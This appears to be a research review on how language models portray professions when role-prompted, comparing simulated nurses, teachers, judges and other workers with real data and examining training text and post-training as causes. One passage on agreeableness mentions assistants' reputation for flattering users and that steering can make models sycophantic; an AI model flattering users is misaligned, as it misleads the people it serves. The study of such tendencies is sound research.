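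The main results come from Gemma-3-4B, a very small model. Trait scores based on its choices correlated with its HEXACO questionnaire scores at only 0.25 to 0.35, so each measure accounts for at most about 12% of the variation in the other. Yost and colleagues regard correlations of that size as normal for two measures of the same trait. The choices predicted performance elsewhere better than the questionnaire did. Agreeableness measured by choices correlated at 0.70 with results on a test of emotional understanding, compared with 0.51 for agreeableness measured by the questionnaire.

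The scenario explained 38.9% of the variation in the choices, while the average effect of the officer's persona explained 3.8%. A model that seems to have a strong character on a questionnaire may therefore act mostly according to the situation. No real officers took the test, so the study can't show whether its simulated officers are caricatures, but the format would suit a comparison between the two well.

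A personality questionnaire can get consistent answers from a model and still give a poor picture of how that model would behave as a nurse. Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* reports that a team from Cambridge and Google DeepMind tested 18 models and found that their personalities could be reliably measured and precisely shaped. But consistent answers to similar items may mean only that a model recognises the trait being tested.

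### How much wording alone can explain

People and models both tend to give similar answers to questions with similar meanings. A model could therefore produce a believable set of answers just by matching the wording, without knowing much about the person or profession. To test how well such matching works, *LLMs as survey respondents* (Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl, 2026) compared Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT 5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small with a much simpler method. This method turned each possible answer into a numerical representation of its meaning and chose the one most similar to an answer the person had already given.

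The researchers hid some of the answers from two surveys, one on automated cars and one on light electric vehicles. In the first, the language models always predicted the hidden answers better than the simple method did. In the second, they had no clear advantage when only 20% of each person's answers were known. When half were known, Gemini and GPT did better than the simple method, but Mistral didn't. Only the first survey's data are public, so memorised material may have helped the models predict its answers.

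Neither survey was about personality or professions, but the same comparison would be useful there. A simulated nurse who is kind on one item may be kind on every similar item because the sentences resemble each other. This would make trait scores more extreme. If answers to k items have an average correlation of r, the standard deviation of their mean is

SD of trait score = SD of one item · √((1 + (k − 1)·r) / k)

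When a trait score is the average of ten items, raising the correlation between items (r) from 0.2 to 0.7 increases the score's standard deviation from 0.53 to 0.85 of an item's standard deviation. The trait scores spread about 60% more widely, even though the answers to each item are no more extreme than before. Some of the "polarised" profiles in the teacher study could have arisen this way.

### What the artifacts cannot explain

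The questionnaire evidence for a loss of variety is weak wherever researchers used temperature 0, kept only the most frequent answer or repeated one generic prompt. The evidence for idealisation is stronger, because models do choose flattering answers. However, they also choose them without a professional role, which makes the missing control in the teacher study more serious. The evidence for exaggeration is the most uncertain, because applicant-style answers and obvious items could each produce the same result.

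The results from legal cases don't depend on personality scales. The judge chooses which state's law applies instead of rating their own honesty, and that decision is compared directly rather than through a trait score. GPT-5 may still have chosen the answer that an ideal judge ought to give, but in that case idealisation affected the decision itself and was not a by-product of the test.

The scoring also cannot explain why GPT-5 always chose Kansas law in the South Dakota cases where most judges chose Nebraska law. A low temperature could make a model repeat one answer, but a model that had learned how those judges decide would have repeated "Nebraska".

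## Do the archetypes come from the training text?

A language model learns about judges only from text, and a legal textbook explains which state's law a court should apply, not how often real judges apply the other state's law. A model could therefore learn its training text accurately and still have a distorted picture of the profession. Jiang and colleagues explain the idealised teachers in their study this way, suggesting that the training data contain too many "structured, value-oriented" texts, which reinforce approved traits and hide the variety among real people.

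### How text could produce an archetype

A base model's prediction after "as a nurse, I" depends on what tends to follow those and similar words in its training text. Much of the writing that mentions nurses has a purpose other than describing them accurately. Employers advertise for someone compassionate who stays calm under pressure. Codes of conduct set out how nurses ought to behave, and people who give interview advice tell applicants how to give the impression that they behave that way. A novelist needs a nurse whom readers will recognise within a page. None of these writers has a reason to mention ordinary facts about nurses, such as that they are about as tidy as other people.

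These texts would distort a profession in different ways. Advertisements and codes describe the ideal worker, so a model that learns from them should idealise the profession. Fiction and jokes dwell on whatever sets a profession apart, so learning from them should lead the model to exaggerate those traits. For example, an advertisement describes a sales manager as a supportive team leader, while a comedy shows a pushy one.

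A short role prompt then gives the model little other information. "You are a nurse" doesn't specify a childhood, a home town, a bad back or the other kinds of things that make real nurses differ from one another. The model has to answer 60 personality items based on the small part of a person that the job title describes.

### How small differences become large ones

A theory of human stereotypes explains why writers might overstate the differences between professions. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, start from the idea that people judge a group by the traits that distinguish it, even when those traits are rare. They measure how distinctive, or "representative", a trait is with a ratio:

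R = share of the group with the trait / share of a comparison group with the trait

The higher R is, the more easily the trait comes to mind and the more people overestimate how common it is. For example, many Americans think of Floridians as elderly, although only about 17% are 65 or older and far more are between 19 and 44. Old age comes to mind because the share of older people is where Florida's age distribution differs most from the rest of the country's.

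Actors, who had the highest mean neuroticism in the Estonian data, show how this could work for a profession. If scores follow a bell curve, about 26% of actors have a T-score above 65, compared with about 7% of the population. R is therefore close to 4, which makes the very anxious actor a distinctive type, even though about three in four actors don't score that high. Higher scores are more distinctive of actors but less common among them. Above 70, R rises to about 6, while the share of actors falls to 14%.

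Bordalo and colleagues allow for several ways of weighting a trait by its distinctiveness. One convenient version is

believed share = real share · R^θ / (sum of the same product over all types)

where θ measures how strongly distinctiveness distorts belief. At θ = 0 beliefs are accurate. Suppose θ is 1, and divide actors into those above 65 and everyone else, for whom R is about 0.79. The two products are 0.26 × 3.9 = 1.01 and 0.74 × 0.79 = 0.59, so the believed share of very anxious actors is 1.01 / 1.60, or 63%. With θ at 0.5 it would be 44%. These values of θ are illustrations, not estimates.

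The same weighting has a simple effect on averages. When a group and its comparison group have bell curves of equal width, the believed mean moves away from the comparison group by θ times the real difference. Bordalo and colleagues derive a formula of the same form as an approximation for other distributions. In the notation of the first section, with the general population as the comparison group, it becomes

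m_j = (1 + θ) · h_j

This is the equation for a caricature with a = 0 and b = 1 + θ, so the theory predicts exaggeration without idealisation. Real psychologists average 3.5 points below the population for conscientiousness, so with θ at 1 a simulated psychologist would be 7 points below. Idealisation would raise the score instead. Professions with an unflattering trait are therefore the best test of which is happening. Teachers are a poor test because people generally expect them to be honest and patient.

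The theory also predicts a loss of variety if people forget the undistinctive members of a group altogether, because they then believe the group varies less than it does. If people only give those members less weight, and the trait follows a bell curve, the spread they believe in stays the same.

Human stereotypes don't always exaggerate. In the research that Bordalo and colleagues review, beliefs about race and gender are often roughly accurate, while the evidence for exaggeration is stronger for age and politics. It's unclear from the review whether beliefs about occupations are roughly accurate or exaggerated.

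The theory also describes human memory, not next-word prediction. A perfect next-word predictor would reproduce the frequencies in its training text. If 40% of the actors in that text were anxious, 40% of the actors it wrote about would be anxious too. A model that caricatures a profession is therefore either copying exaggeration from human writers or adding its own.

### Do language models exaggerate group differences?

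In an early test, *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023) described a shy, withdrawn but helpful man named Steve to three models and asked how likely he was to have each of five jobs. All three favoured librarian. The result is weak evidence about role prompts, because the models inferred a job from a personality rather than a personality from a job. The problem is also so famous that the models may have learned the usual answer from text about it.

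In *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested the theory's equations on American politics. They asked six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, where the Democratic and Republican parties stood on ten issues, such as whether the government should provide health insurance. They compared the answers with the positions each party's supporters gave for themselves and with other people's guesses about the parties.

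People placed the Republican Party's position beyond its average supporter's by 0.44 times the real gap between the two parties' supporters. The figure was between 0.59 and 0.89 for four of the models, and 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro. A party's official position may really be more extreme than its supporters' views, but that can't explain why the models overshot more than people who answered the same question. But the figures varied so much from issue to issue that only GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro differ clearly from the human guessers. On a questionnaire about moral values, the models' figures ranged from 0.90 down to −0.33 for Llama 3, which understated the difference.

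These results show that models exaggerate, but not that distinctiveness is the cause. The study does calculate how much of each error the most distinctive answers would explain, but it does this one question at a time, using the same gap between the model's answer and the real average, so a positive result mostly restates that the model exaggerated. It would be better to test whether models exaggerate most on the issues where the distinctive answers are most distinctive, as Bordalo and colleagues did for people.

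Two studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether models exaggerate. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) describes its simulated population as a caricature because political views explained 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers about gender roles, but only about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes. But the share could be that large simply because the models' answers varied too little within each political group, as in the earlier calculation for openness. Shrinking the spread within each group to a quarter of its real size would be enough. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) found "a hedge, not a caricature" for people defined by combinations of characteristics. Answers within a group were more spread out than real ones, and the groups differed too little from one another.

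The newest evidence suggests that the strongest models now estimate differences between groups fairly well. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) had eleven GPT and Claude models predict survey results for 20 groups, such as women or younger voters. It expressed each model's accuracy as the number of real group members a pollster would have to interview to do equally well. For Claude Fable 5.2, that number was 27, rising to 163 when the prompt included the survey's result for the whole population.

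Most of the improvement across models came from simple arithmetic. A model's errors for a group and for the whole population were usually similar, so adding its predicted gap between the two to the real overall result removed most of the shared error. This would not have worked if the model had badly exaggerated the gaps. If it had doubled every gap, the sum would have been no more accurate than using the overall result for every group, which was worth only 15 people. These results don't show how accurately the same models represent the differences between professions, but they are a reason not to assume that the exaggeration found in GPT-3.5 or Llama 3 persists in these models.

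### Tracing a stereotype to the training text

Researchers can trace an archetype to its source only if the model's training text is public. The Allen Institute for AI has published the training text for its OLMo models, and the best evidence from them concerns gender. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) searched Dolma, the training text of the first OLMo model, for 220 occupations. They sampled 100,000 documents per occupation and counted how often words such as "he" and "she" appeared in the same sentence as the job title. They then had the base model and two assistants made from it complete or answer prompts about each occupation, which produced over three million texts.

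In Dolma, only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones, and women's share was generally lower than in the US workforce. Occupations that appeared mostly with men in Dolma also did so in the base model's output, whatever the prompt or sampling settings.

The base model's output was also more skewed by sex than its training text. The average occupation was 25 percentage points from an even split between the sexes in Dolma (equivalent to 75–25) and 35 points from one in the base model's output (85–15). Thaler and colleagues call this amplification, but it isn't quite exaggeration in the sense used here. Women's share fell across most occupations, so much of the change was a general shift toward men rather than a widening of the differences between jobs. The comparison is also imperfect, because the study counted individual words in the training text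 but whole responses in the output, and discarded responses that mentioned both sexes.

The link to the original training text weakened after post-training. One assistant portrayed a higher share of women than the actual workforce has in most occupations, but it still portrayed fewer women in manual jobs than in others.

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) found a similar split in a newer model, OLMo 3 7B. The researchers asked the base model and versions from three successive stages of post-training for short stories about workers in 15 occupations, without specifying a gender. Occupation had by far the largest effect on the worker's gender. A secretary's odds of being a woman were about 8 times an artist's, and a carpenter's were less than a hundredth of an artist's.

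Each stage of post-training then raised the odds of a female worker, until they were 3.14 times those of the base model. For an occupation that the base model had split evenly, that would mean about 76% women. The example answers used in the first stage don't explain the rise, because female words were only 7.7% more common in them than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were male.

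Word counts are a crude measure of what a model learns from a text, and Gadhia and colleagues did not analyse the much larger body of text behind the base model. Even so, both OLMo studies fit an account in which the ordering of occupations is already present in the base model and later training can move all of them in one direction. Text would then be a good candidate to explain the differences between professions in the caricature equation, but a weaker one to explain the constant a.

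### An audit of invented workers

The largest comparison of invented workers with real ones also concerns demographics. *Race and Gender in LLM-Generated Personas* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compares official labour statistics with profiles of workers in 41 US occupations written by GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Medium. Each profile included a name, gender, ethnicity and biography. The paper reports over 1.5 million profiles, although 10,000 per occupation for three of the models and 1,000 for DeepSeek would make about 1.27 million.

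The models under-represented White workers by 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9, and over-represented Hispanic workers by 17 and Asian workers by 12. These figures are averages over occupations and models. The study also fitted a line for each group, much like the caricature equation. The shift measures how far the models were from reality for an occupation with a middling share of that group, and a slope above 1 again means exaggeration.

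| Group | Shift, all models (points) | Shift, lowest to highest model | Slope, all models | Slope, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | −6.1 | −7.6 to +10.7 | 1.17 | 1.05 to 1.19 |
| White | −32.1 | −44.3 to −17.7 | 2.13 | 0.94 to 2.52 |
| Black | −10.8 | −11.1 to −10.6 | 0.11 | 0.00 to 0.15 |
| Hispanic | +9.4 | −0.5 to +12.5 | 1.43 | 0.53 to 3.16 |
| Asian | +3.4 | −4.1 to +12.6 | 3.10 | 2.05 to 3.80 |

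All four models amplified the real pattern for Asian workers and, more slightly, for women, making mostly male jobs more male and mostly female jobs more female. Whether they raised or lowered women's share overall is less certain. GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral raised it at the middling occupation and only Gemini lowered it, yet the estimate for all models together is negative. The slope of 0.11 for Black workers reflects their near absence from most occupations, whatever their real share, rather than a fairer distribution. The few exceptions include GPT-4's security guards and bus drivers.

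Some of this amplification can be explained without a theory of stereotypes. All four models made nearly every housekeeper Hispanic, although about half of real housekeepers are. A model that usually gives the most likely answer would exaggerate the proportion in this way, just as keeping only the most frequent answer exaggerates a questionnaire score.

Other results fit neither explanation. Mistral's nurses were Hispanic 90 percentage points more often than real nurses, so at most 10% of real nurses can be Hispanic. Hispanic people make up nearly a fifth of US workers, so being Hispanic is neither the most common background among nurses nor distinctive of them. By the reasoning of Bordalo and colleagues, Mistral should have produced too few Hispanic nurses.

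The large drop in White workers is also hard to trace to the training text, since English-language writing seems unlikely to under-represent White people by 30 points. Post-training could have caused it, or a prompt that asks for each person's ethnicity might encourage a model to choose a minority. Van der Linden and colleagues think the patterns shared by all four models probably come from similar training data and processes, but they examined no training data. They also used a single prompt and acknowledge that its wording could be responsible.

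An invented nurse's ethnicity is not evidence about the nurse's personality, but the audit is still useful here, mainly because it has many occupations, several models and a large human baseline, which most personality studies lack. It found large shifts as well as amplification, and the size of both depended on the model and the group.

### What the text explanation leaves open

Jiang and colleagues inferred their explanation from the models' scores. They did not examine any training text, test a base model or compare professions that writers portray in different ways. The same scores would result if post-training had taught the models to sound honest and calm in every role.

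A more basic objection is that the training text also contains what practitioners write about themselves. According to *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?* (2024), developers frequently train language models on Reddit as well as Wikipedia. On Reddit, teachers complain about their pupils and nurses admit to being exhausted. Models evidently learn some of this unflattering material, since most of those in the educator-role study could play a bad teacher on request. That leaves the question of why the job title alone brings out flattering material instead.

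One possible reason is that people who write candidly about their work seldom state their profession the way a role prompt does. A teacher complaining to other teachers doesn't need to begin with "as a teacher". Someone who does is often claiming authority in front of outsiders, and so has a reason to sound professional. The words "teacher" and "nurse" in a prompt might therefore lead a model to imitate official and public writing, while slang, shift times and complaints about management would lead it to imitate candid writing. This is a conjecture, but it is easy to test. If it is right, a questionnaire presented as a thread on a teachers' forum should produce a less ideal teacher than "Please play the role of a teacher" does.

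### What a direct test would need

To test this directly, researchers could take an open corpus such as Dolma, separate out job advertisements, codes of conduct, fiction and practitioners' own posts, and rate how each kind of text portrays the personality of people in many occupations. Comparing those ratings with the Estonian scores would show which kinds of text, if any, idealise or exaggerate. *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?* is a partial model, since it compares how Wikipedia and Reddit mention workers' gender with US labour statistics. It also tests whether the pattern changes when Llama 2 rewrites Wikipedia text, which matters because newer training data include a growing amount of model-written text.

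The next step would be to test the base model trained on that corpus, before post-training could change its answers. The most informative occupations would be those the text portrays inaccurately. For example, real psychologists score below average on conscientiousness. If writers portray them as highly conscientious, a model trained on that writing should do the same. If the base model's psychologists were varied and ordinary, and only the finished assistant's were ideal, the training text could not be the main cause.

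The theory of distinctive traits needs a separate test. It implies that a stereotype changes with the comparison group. In an example from Bordalo and colleagues, red hair distinguishes the Irish from other Europeans but not from Scots, so compared with Scots, the Irish seem mainly Catholic. If a model works the same way, it should portray a nurse differently when the prompt also mentions surgeons than when it mentions accountants.

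All of this would still be correlational, because a model and its training text could agree for other reasons. To establish a cause, researchers would have to train small models on different versions of the corpus, for example one with job advertisements and codes of conduct removed and another with the same amount of unrelated text removed. If both models described equally saintly nurses, the advertisements and codes would not be the cause.

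## Does post-training push every role toward the same character?

Giving a model a job title brings out flattering answers, even though its training text also contains candid and unflattering ones. Post-training may be one reason, because raters tend to reward warm, careful and helpful answers, and a model may keep that manner in any role it plays. The same training may also narrow the range of answers, which would make simulated members of a profession too similar.

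### How a rater's taste changes a role

In RLHF, each answer has a reward r that stands for how much raters like it. Training raises the average reward but charges a price for moving away from the model's starting point:

average reward − β · (distance from the base model)

The distance grows as the trained model gives some answers much more probability than the base model did. A large β keeps the two models close, while a small β lets the reward dominate. (The starting point is usually a model that has already learned from example answers, but the mathematics is the same.) For any prompt, the best solution is

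trained probability ∝ base probability × exp(r / β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". If the reward for answer A exceeds the reward for answer B by Δr, training multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(Δr / β).

Suppose a base model chooses the warmer of two replies 60% of the time when it plays a nurse and 40% of the time when it plays an estate agent, and post-training multiplies the odds of the warm reply by 9 in both roles. The rates rise to 93% for the nurse and 86% for the estate agent. Both roles become warmer, which people admire, and the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 7 because neither rate can pass 100%. On its own, the same push toward warmth in every role would idealise both professions and hide some of the difference between them.

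The example depends on raters wanting the same manner from every role. Someone who asks for a stern judge may reward sternness, and then the shift would differ between roles. Raters may also see few role prompts, in which case the model's manner in a role depends on how it generalises from ordinary requests.

### Why the range of answers narrows

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters also prefer text that sounds familiar. They measure familiarity by the probability that a base model gives the text, and write the reward as

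r = true quality + α · log(base probability)

where α is the strength of the preference. Putting this reward into the earlier formula gives

trained probability ∝ (base probability)^γ × exp(true quality / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If raters prefer typical answers at all, γ is above 1. Among equally good answers, only this exponent changes the relative probabilities, and it shifts probability from rare answers to common ones. With γ at 10, for example, a 55 to 45 split becomes about 88 to 12, because (55/45)^10 is about 7.4.

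The table shows the effect on a base model that starts with exactly the right proportions.

| Practitioners who choose the more common answer | γ = 2 | γ = 5 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 60% | 73% | 88% |
| 60% | 69% | 88% | 98% |
| 75% | 90% | 99.6% | 100% |
| 90% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

For a one-word answer, a γ of 10 has the same effect as a temperature of 0.1. A researcher who sets the temperature to 1 to preserve variety would still get the narrowed answers, because the narrowing is now part of the model.

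Narrowing can also exaggerate or hide differences between professions, just as keeping only a model's most frequent answer does. With γ at 10, a gap between 55% of nurses and 45% of engineers would grow from 10 points to 76. For a question with two answers, both effects of training fit on one line:

log-odds after training = γ · (log-odds before) + Δr/β

Δr is the difference in true quality as raters see it, including any preference for warmth. This equation has the same form as the caricature equation in the first section, with γ as the slope and Δr/β as the shared shift. In principle, post-training alone could therefore idealise a profession, exaggerate it and reduce its variety.

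The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates the size, α, from 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to score the more typical answer as more helpful, and α was 0.57 when typicality was measured with one base model and 0.65 with another. But equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and if typical text is also clearer, part of α reflects a preference for clarity.

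The estimate also uses the average log-probability per token (a word or word fragment), while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. With β at 0.1, an α of 0.57 gives a γ of 6.7 for a one-token answer but only about 1.06 for a 100-token answer. A questionnaire rating is one token long, but the raters in this dataset judged ordinary replies, not ratings on a personality scale. The true γ for a questionnaire is therefore unknown, and the tenth power is an illustration.

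*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on example answers can make a model's output either more or less varied, depending on the model and the dataset. The evidence that post-training narrows output is stronger for training on people's preferences.

### From base model to assistant

If post-training creates the flattering character, questionnaire scores should change when a developer turns a base model into an assistant. *The Personality Illusion* tested this by comparing the base and post-trained versions of six small open models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. The prompts assigned no profession, and each model answered every item 27 times under varied prompts and temperatures.

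The assistants scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism. The study puts the differences at about 1.5, 0.5 and 1 standard deviations, but its statistics come from a regression that uses all the traits to predict whether a model is an assistant. Coefficients from such a regression don't measure the distance between two averages, so the directions are more reliable than the sizes. The regression found no significant effect for conscientiousness or extraversion, but it only tests what each trait adds to the prediction beyond the others, so conscientiousness could still have risen along with openness.

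After post-training, answers also became more consistent between repeated runs of the same model on every Big Five trait except agreeableness. This is different from similarity among simulated individuals. Some of the change may come from learning how to fill in a questionnaire, since base models are poor at following instructions, and a model that answers partly at random will vary a lot and score near the middle of each scale.

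### Professional roles are already close to the assistant

*The Assistant Axis* examined activations, the numbers a network computes as it produces text, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions in each of 275 roles, and the researchers averaged the activations for each role. The direction along which these averages varied most was nearly the same in all three models, with ghosts, bards and tricksters toward one end and consultants, reviewers and analysts toward the other. The default Assistant was almost at the consultants' end.

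Models in roles near that end usually took on the job but still described themselves as an AI. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. So Qwen was able to invent a human economist, but its default character prevented it.

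Not every job is close to the Assistant. In Qwen, actors were near the opposite end, so findings about lawyers or researchers may not apply to performers. Consultants and reviewers write similar explanatory prose, so some of the closeness in activations may reflect writing style more than personality.

The same study makes it harder to separate the effects of post-training from those of the training text. The researchers took the axis from post-trained models and used it to steer two base models. Steering toward the Assistant made the base models more likely to complete "My job is to" with supportive work, such as a therapist's or a consultant's, and to describe themselves as friendly, kind or helpful. The Assistant thus seems to draw on helpful professionals that base models had already learned about from text. A simulated therapist may resemble the Assistant partly because the Assistant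 was based partly on therapists, in which case post-training strengthens an existing archetype.

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, reply to hypothetical patients and scored the replies for 17 traits that a clinician might show. A psychologist who had not seen the results marked seven of the traits as desirable and ten as undesirable.

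Both models strongly showed the same six traits by default, including empathy, trustworthiness and emotional containment, and all six were on the desirable list. Six traits drawn at random would all be desirable only about once in 1,800 draws. None of the undesirable traits, such as premature reassurance or excessive validation, was a default. Results were similar for primary school teaching, where six of eight desirable-sounding traits were defaults in Qwen3-8B and seven in gpt-oss-20b. The exceptions were expressive traits such as playfulness.

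These defaults look like a professional ideal, but the study didn't measure how often real clinicians show the same traits. It also relied on one psychologist's judgment, and gpt-oss-20b scored all the replies, including its own.

### Where people agree and where they don't

The narrowing formula implies that post-training should distort answers more on questions that divide people than on those where nearly everyone agrees. When γ is 10, the error is 33 points for a 55 to 45 split but only 10 points for a 90 to 10 split.

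*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test. It measured how well 45 models could predict how groups of people had answered questions from 20 datasets, which covered opinions, moral dilemmas, economic choices and personality. A score of 100 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means one no better than dividing people evenly among the options. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

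Hu and colleagues examined how the change in score after post-training varied with disagreement among the people being predicted, using 13 pairs of base and post-trained models. They measured disagreement by normalised entropy (0 for full agreement, 1 for an even split). Post-training improved scores by up to 40 points where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew and vanished at an entropy of about 0.8, which is a split of about 76 to 24 on a two-option question. Above that level, post-training made the predictions worse.

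The correlation between disagreement and the benefit of post-training was −0.942, but it was calculated from averages over many questions, so the effect on any single question is less predictable. Hu and colleagues estimated that narrower predictions lowered the models' scores by 1.74 points, while post-training's other effects, probably including better instruction-following, raised them by 6.46. Post-training therefore made the models better simulators overall.

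The problem may be worse with ordinary role prompts than in SimBench. SimBench read a base model's prediction from the probabilities it gave to the options, but asked assistants to state percentages, such as 30% for one option and 70% for the other. Hu and colleagues found that asking assistants for percentages gave clearly better results than reading their probabilities. A role prompt normally asks for one answer from one person, so it loses this advantage.

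SimBench also offers slight evidence of idealisation. Its five best models, all assistants, predicted answers to a questionnaire on Machiavellianism less accurately than a guess that every answer was equally common. But they did just as badly on ratings of jokes, so a tendency to avoid portraying bad motives can't be the whole reason.

### Different personas, similar answers

A role prompt can specify much more than a job title. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 personas with 26 characteristics each, including age, country, political ideology and hobbies. They compared the personas' Big Five personality answers with those of 2,058 Americans. One of their measures, coverage, is the share of real people whose pattern of answers is similar to that of at least one simulated person. Coverage ranged from 0.06 to 0.80, and adding more personas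 barely raised it.

Each persona had a low, neutral or high level of each trait. The models that followed their personas most faithfully also produced the widest gaps between the high and low groups. In Qwen3-32B, these groups differed by an average of 13.7 standard deviations, while Xiao and colleagues put typical differences between human groups at 0.1 to 0.5.

That comparison overstates the exaggeration, because the personas were defined by the trait in question, unlike typical human groups such as men and women. If we divided people into thirds by their score on a trait, the averages of the top and bottom thirds would differ by about 4 times the standard deviation within each third. A gap of 13.7 standard deviations is still far too large, but much of it reflects reduced variety within each group. Averages on a five-point scale can differ by at most 4 points, so a gap that large implies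 a standard deviation within each group of less than 0.3 points.

Further training on role-play did not restore the variety. Training Llama-3.1-8B on literary characters lowered its coverage from 0.47 to 0.16, and the resulting model gave the neutral answer "3" 84% of the time. Similar training lowered Qwen3-32B's coverage from 0.64 to 0.56. Reinforcement learning then lowered coverage to 0.38, but the models used more of the answer scale than before. Their answers became more varied without becoming more like people's, which the narrowing formula alone doesn't predict.

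The results also depended on the task. The Llama model that collapsed on the personality test gave the widest range of answers of all eight models on moral dilemmas. Xiao and colleagues tested no base models, so their study shows that simulated people are too alike but not that post-training caused this.

### Do base models simulate people better?

In the doctoral dissertation *User Simulation via Language Models*, Kang (2026) argues that many reported failures of simulated people come from using the wrong kind of model. Pretraining heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to something people write, so a base model has to cover many kinds of speaker. Training for reward has no such penalty, so a model can do well by always writing in one approved style. An assistant playing a person may therefore behave as that person ought to rather than as they would.

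Kang compared base models with assistants from seven model families on five collections of conversations, including Reddit threads and people's chats with AI systems. The base models gave higher probability to what people wrote next, which is almost guaranteed because pretraining optimizes for it. The text the models generated is better evidence. The base models' text was closer to human writing overall, more varied in wording and meaning, and more humanlike in its patterns of asking, answering and clarifying.

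SimBench seems to contradict this, since among models with more than 10 billion parameters, the assistants generally beat their base versions. But SimBench tests whether a model can estimate what percentage of a group holds an opinion, which requires knowledge and the ability to follow instructions. An assistant can be good at that and still be poor at continuing a conversation, which requires it to speak as one member of the group. Similarly, in the war crimes case, GPT-4o predicted that judges would disagree but hardly varied its own decisions.

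Kang's speakers were people in everyday conversation and users of AI systems, not nurses or judges at work. A base model might reproduce the variety among these speakers and still misrepresent a profession if its training text does.

### Agreeable, or idealised and calm?

The evidence only partly supports the common view that post-training pushes models toward agreeableness, which comes from assistants' reputation for flattering their users. In the educator-role study, the differences Jiang and colleagues emphasised were higher honesty-humility and lower emotionality. In *The Personality Illusion*, agreeableness rose, but the evidence for that was weaker than for the changes in openness and neuroticism.

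The activation studies support the same conclusion. The traits closest to the default Assistant included calm, methodical and conscientious in Gemma, meticulous and earnest in Qwen, and patient and diplomatic in Llama. Zeng and colleagues found that neither of their models was sycophantic by default, but steering could easily make them so.

Some of the disagreement comes from how questionnaires label traits. Big Five agreeableness includes modesty and straightforwardness, which HEXACO places mostly under honesty-humility. A model that became more honest and modest would therefore score higher on agreeableness in the Big Five and on honesty-humility in HEXACO. "Idealised and calm" describes more of these results than "agreeable" does, but the findings on openness still conflict. *The Personality Illusion* reports higher openness in assistants, whereas steering a Llama base model toward the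 Assistant made it mention creativity and curiosity less often.

Models may also score low on emotionality because they still identify as AIs while playing a role, which is a simpler explanation than an ideal of the calm professional. Such a model has no body to injure, so when playing a teacher it might give a low rating to an item about fear of physical danger, one of the two items on which real teachers scored highest. This would also explain how a model can report little emotion of its own and still respond to patients with empathy. No study has tested this, but researchers could start by checking whether emotionality rises when they steer a model away from the Assistant, as they did with the economist.

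### What a shared character can't explain

If post-training adds the same character to every role, responses should shift toward that character in every profession, and also when the prompt doesn't mention a profession. Professions with an unflattering trait would again be the best test. For example, simulated sales managers should be more agreeable than real ones, even if they are still less agreeable than simulated people in other professions.

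OLMo 3's stories about workers fit this pattern for gender, since post-training raised the odds of a female worker but left large differences between occupations. A shift shared across roles can't explain those differences, or why a simulated economist is introverted or a simulated pastor traditional. Narrowing could magnify such differences, but they have to come from the base model.

A model can also move away from this shared character, as the deliberately flawed teachers in the educator-role study showed. In *The Assistant Axis*, how close a model stayed to its default Assistant character depended largely on the user's latest message. Practical tasks kept it close, while emotional disclosures and questions about its own nature drew it away. A questionnaire is a practical task, so it may show the shared character more strongly than a long conversation with a distressed patient would.

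Warmth also doesn't explain the legal results well. GPT-5 applied the damages cap whenever the law favoured it, while many judges did not. Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, which could have taught GPT-5 to look for the correct answer here. However, nobody has run the case on the same model before and after such training.

The whole explanation has the same gap, because none of these studies compares a base model and the assistant built from it with real practitioners in the same professional roles. Outside researchers can make this comparison only with models whose base versions are public. Another obstacle, which Xiao and colleagues point out, is that base models don't reliably follow an instruction to play someone, so a failure to play the role could look like an effect of missing post-training. One way to avoid this problem is to have both models continue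 the opening of an interview with a nurse.

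## What makes a simulated practitioner more lifelike?

Telling GPT-4o to consider sympathy did not make it decide like the federal judges, and naming a teacher's country did little to bring most models closer to that country's teachers. Researchers have also tried stronger remedies, from asking the model for percentages to retraining it. Some correct a wrong average and others restore variety, but fixing one doesn't always fix the other. In the South Dakota cases, most judges chose Nebraska law but GPT-5 never did. If it had tossed a coin, its choices would have varied as much as the judges' did, but it would still have chosen Nebraska law too rarely. Always choosing Nebraska law would have matched most of the judges but shown none of their disagreement.

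### Asking for percentages

The easiest change is to ask a model what share of nurses would choose each answer, instead of asking it to answer as one nurse. Researchers can then draw simulated answers in those proportions, which preserves disagreement that a single most likely answer would hide.

However, this method can't correct errors in what the model has learned about nurses. *When Synthetic Users Fail* tested both formats on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama 3 models, which answered survey questions as people with given demographic characteristics. It compared the results with a simple table of how real people with the same characteristics had answered. Even when the models stated percentages, they gave people's actual answers a lower probability than the table did. Stating percentages can still help. In SimBench, they improved on the probabilities that assistants assigned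 to each option.

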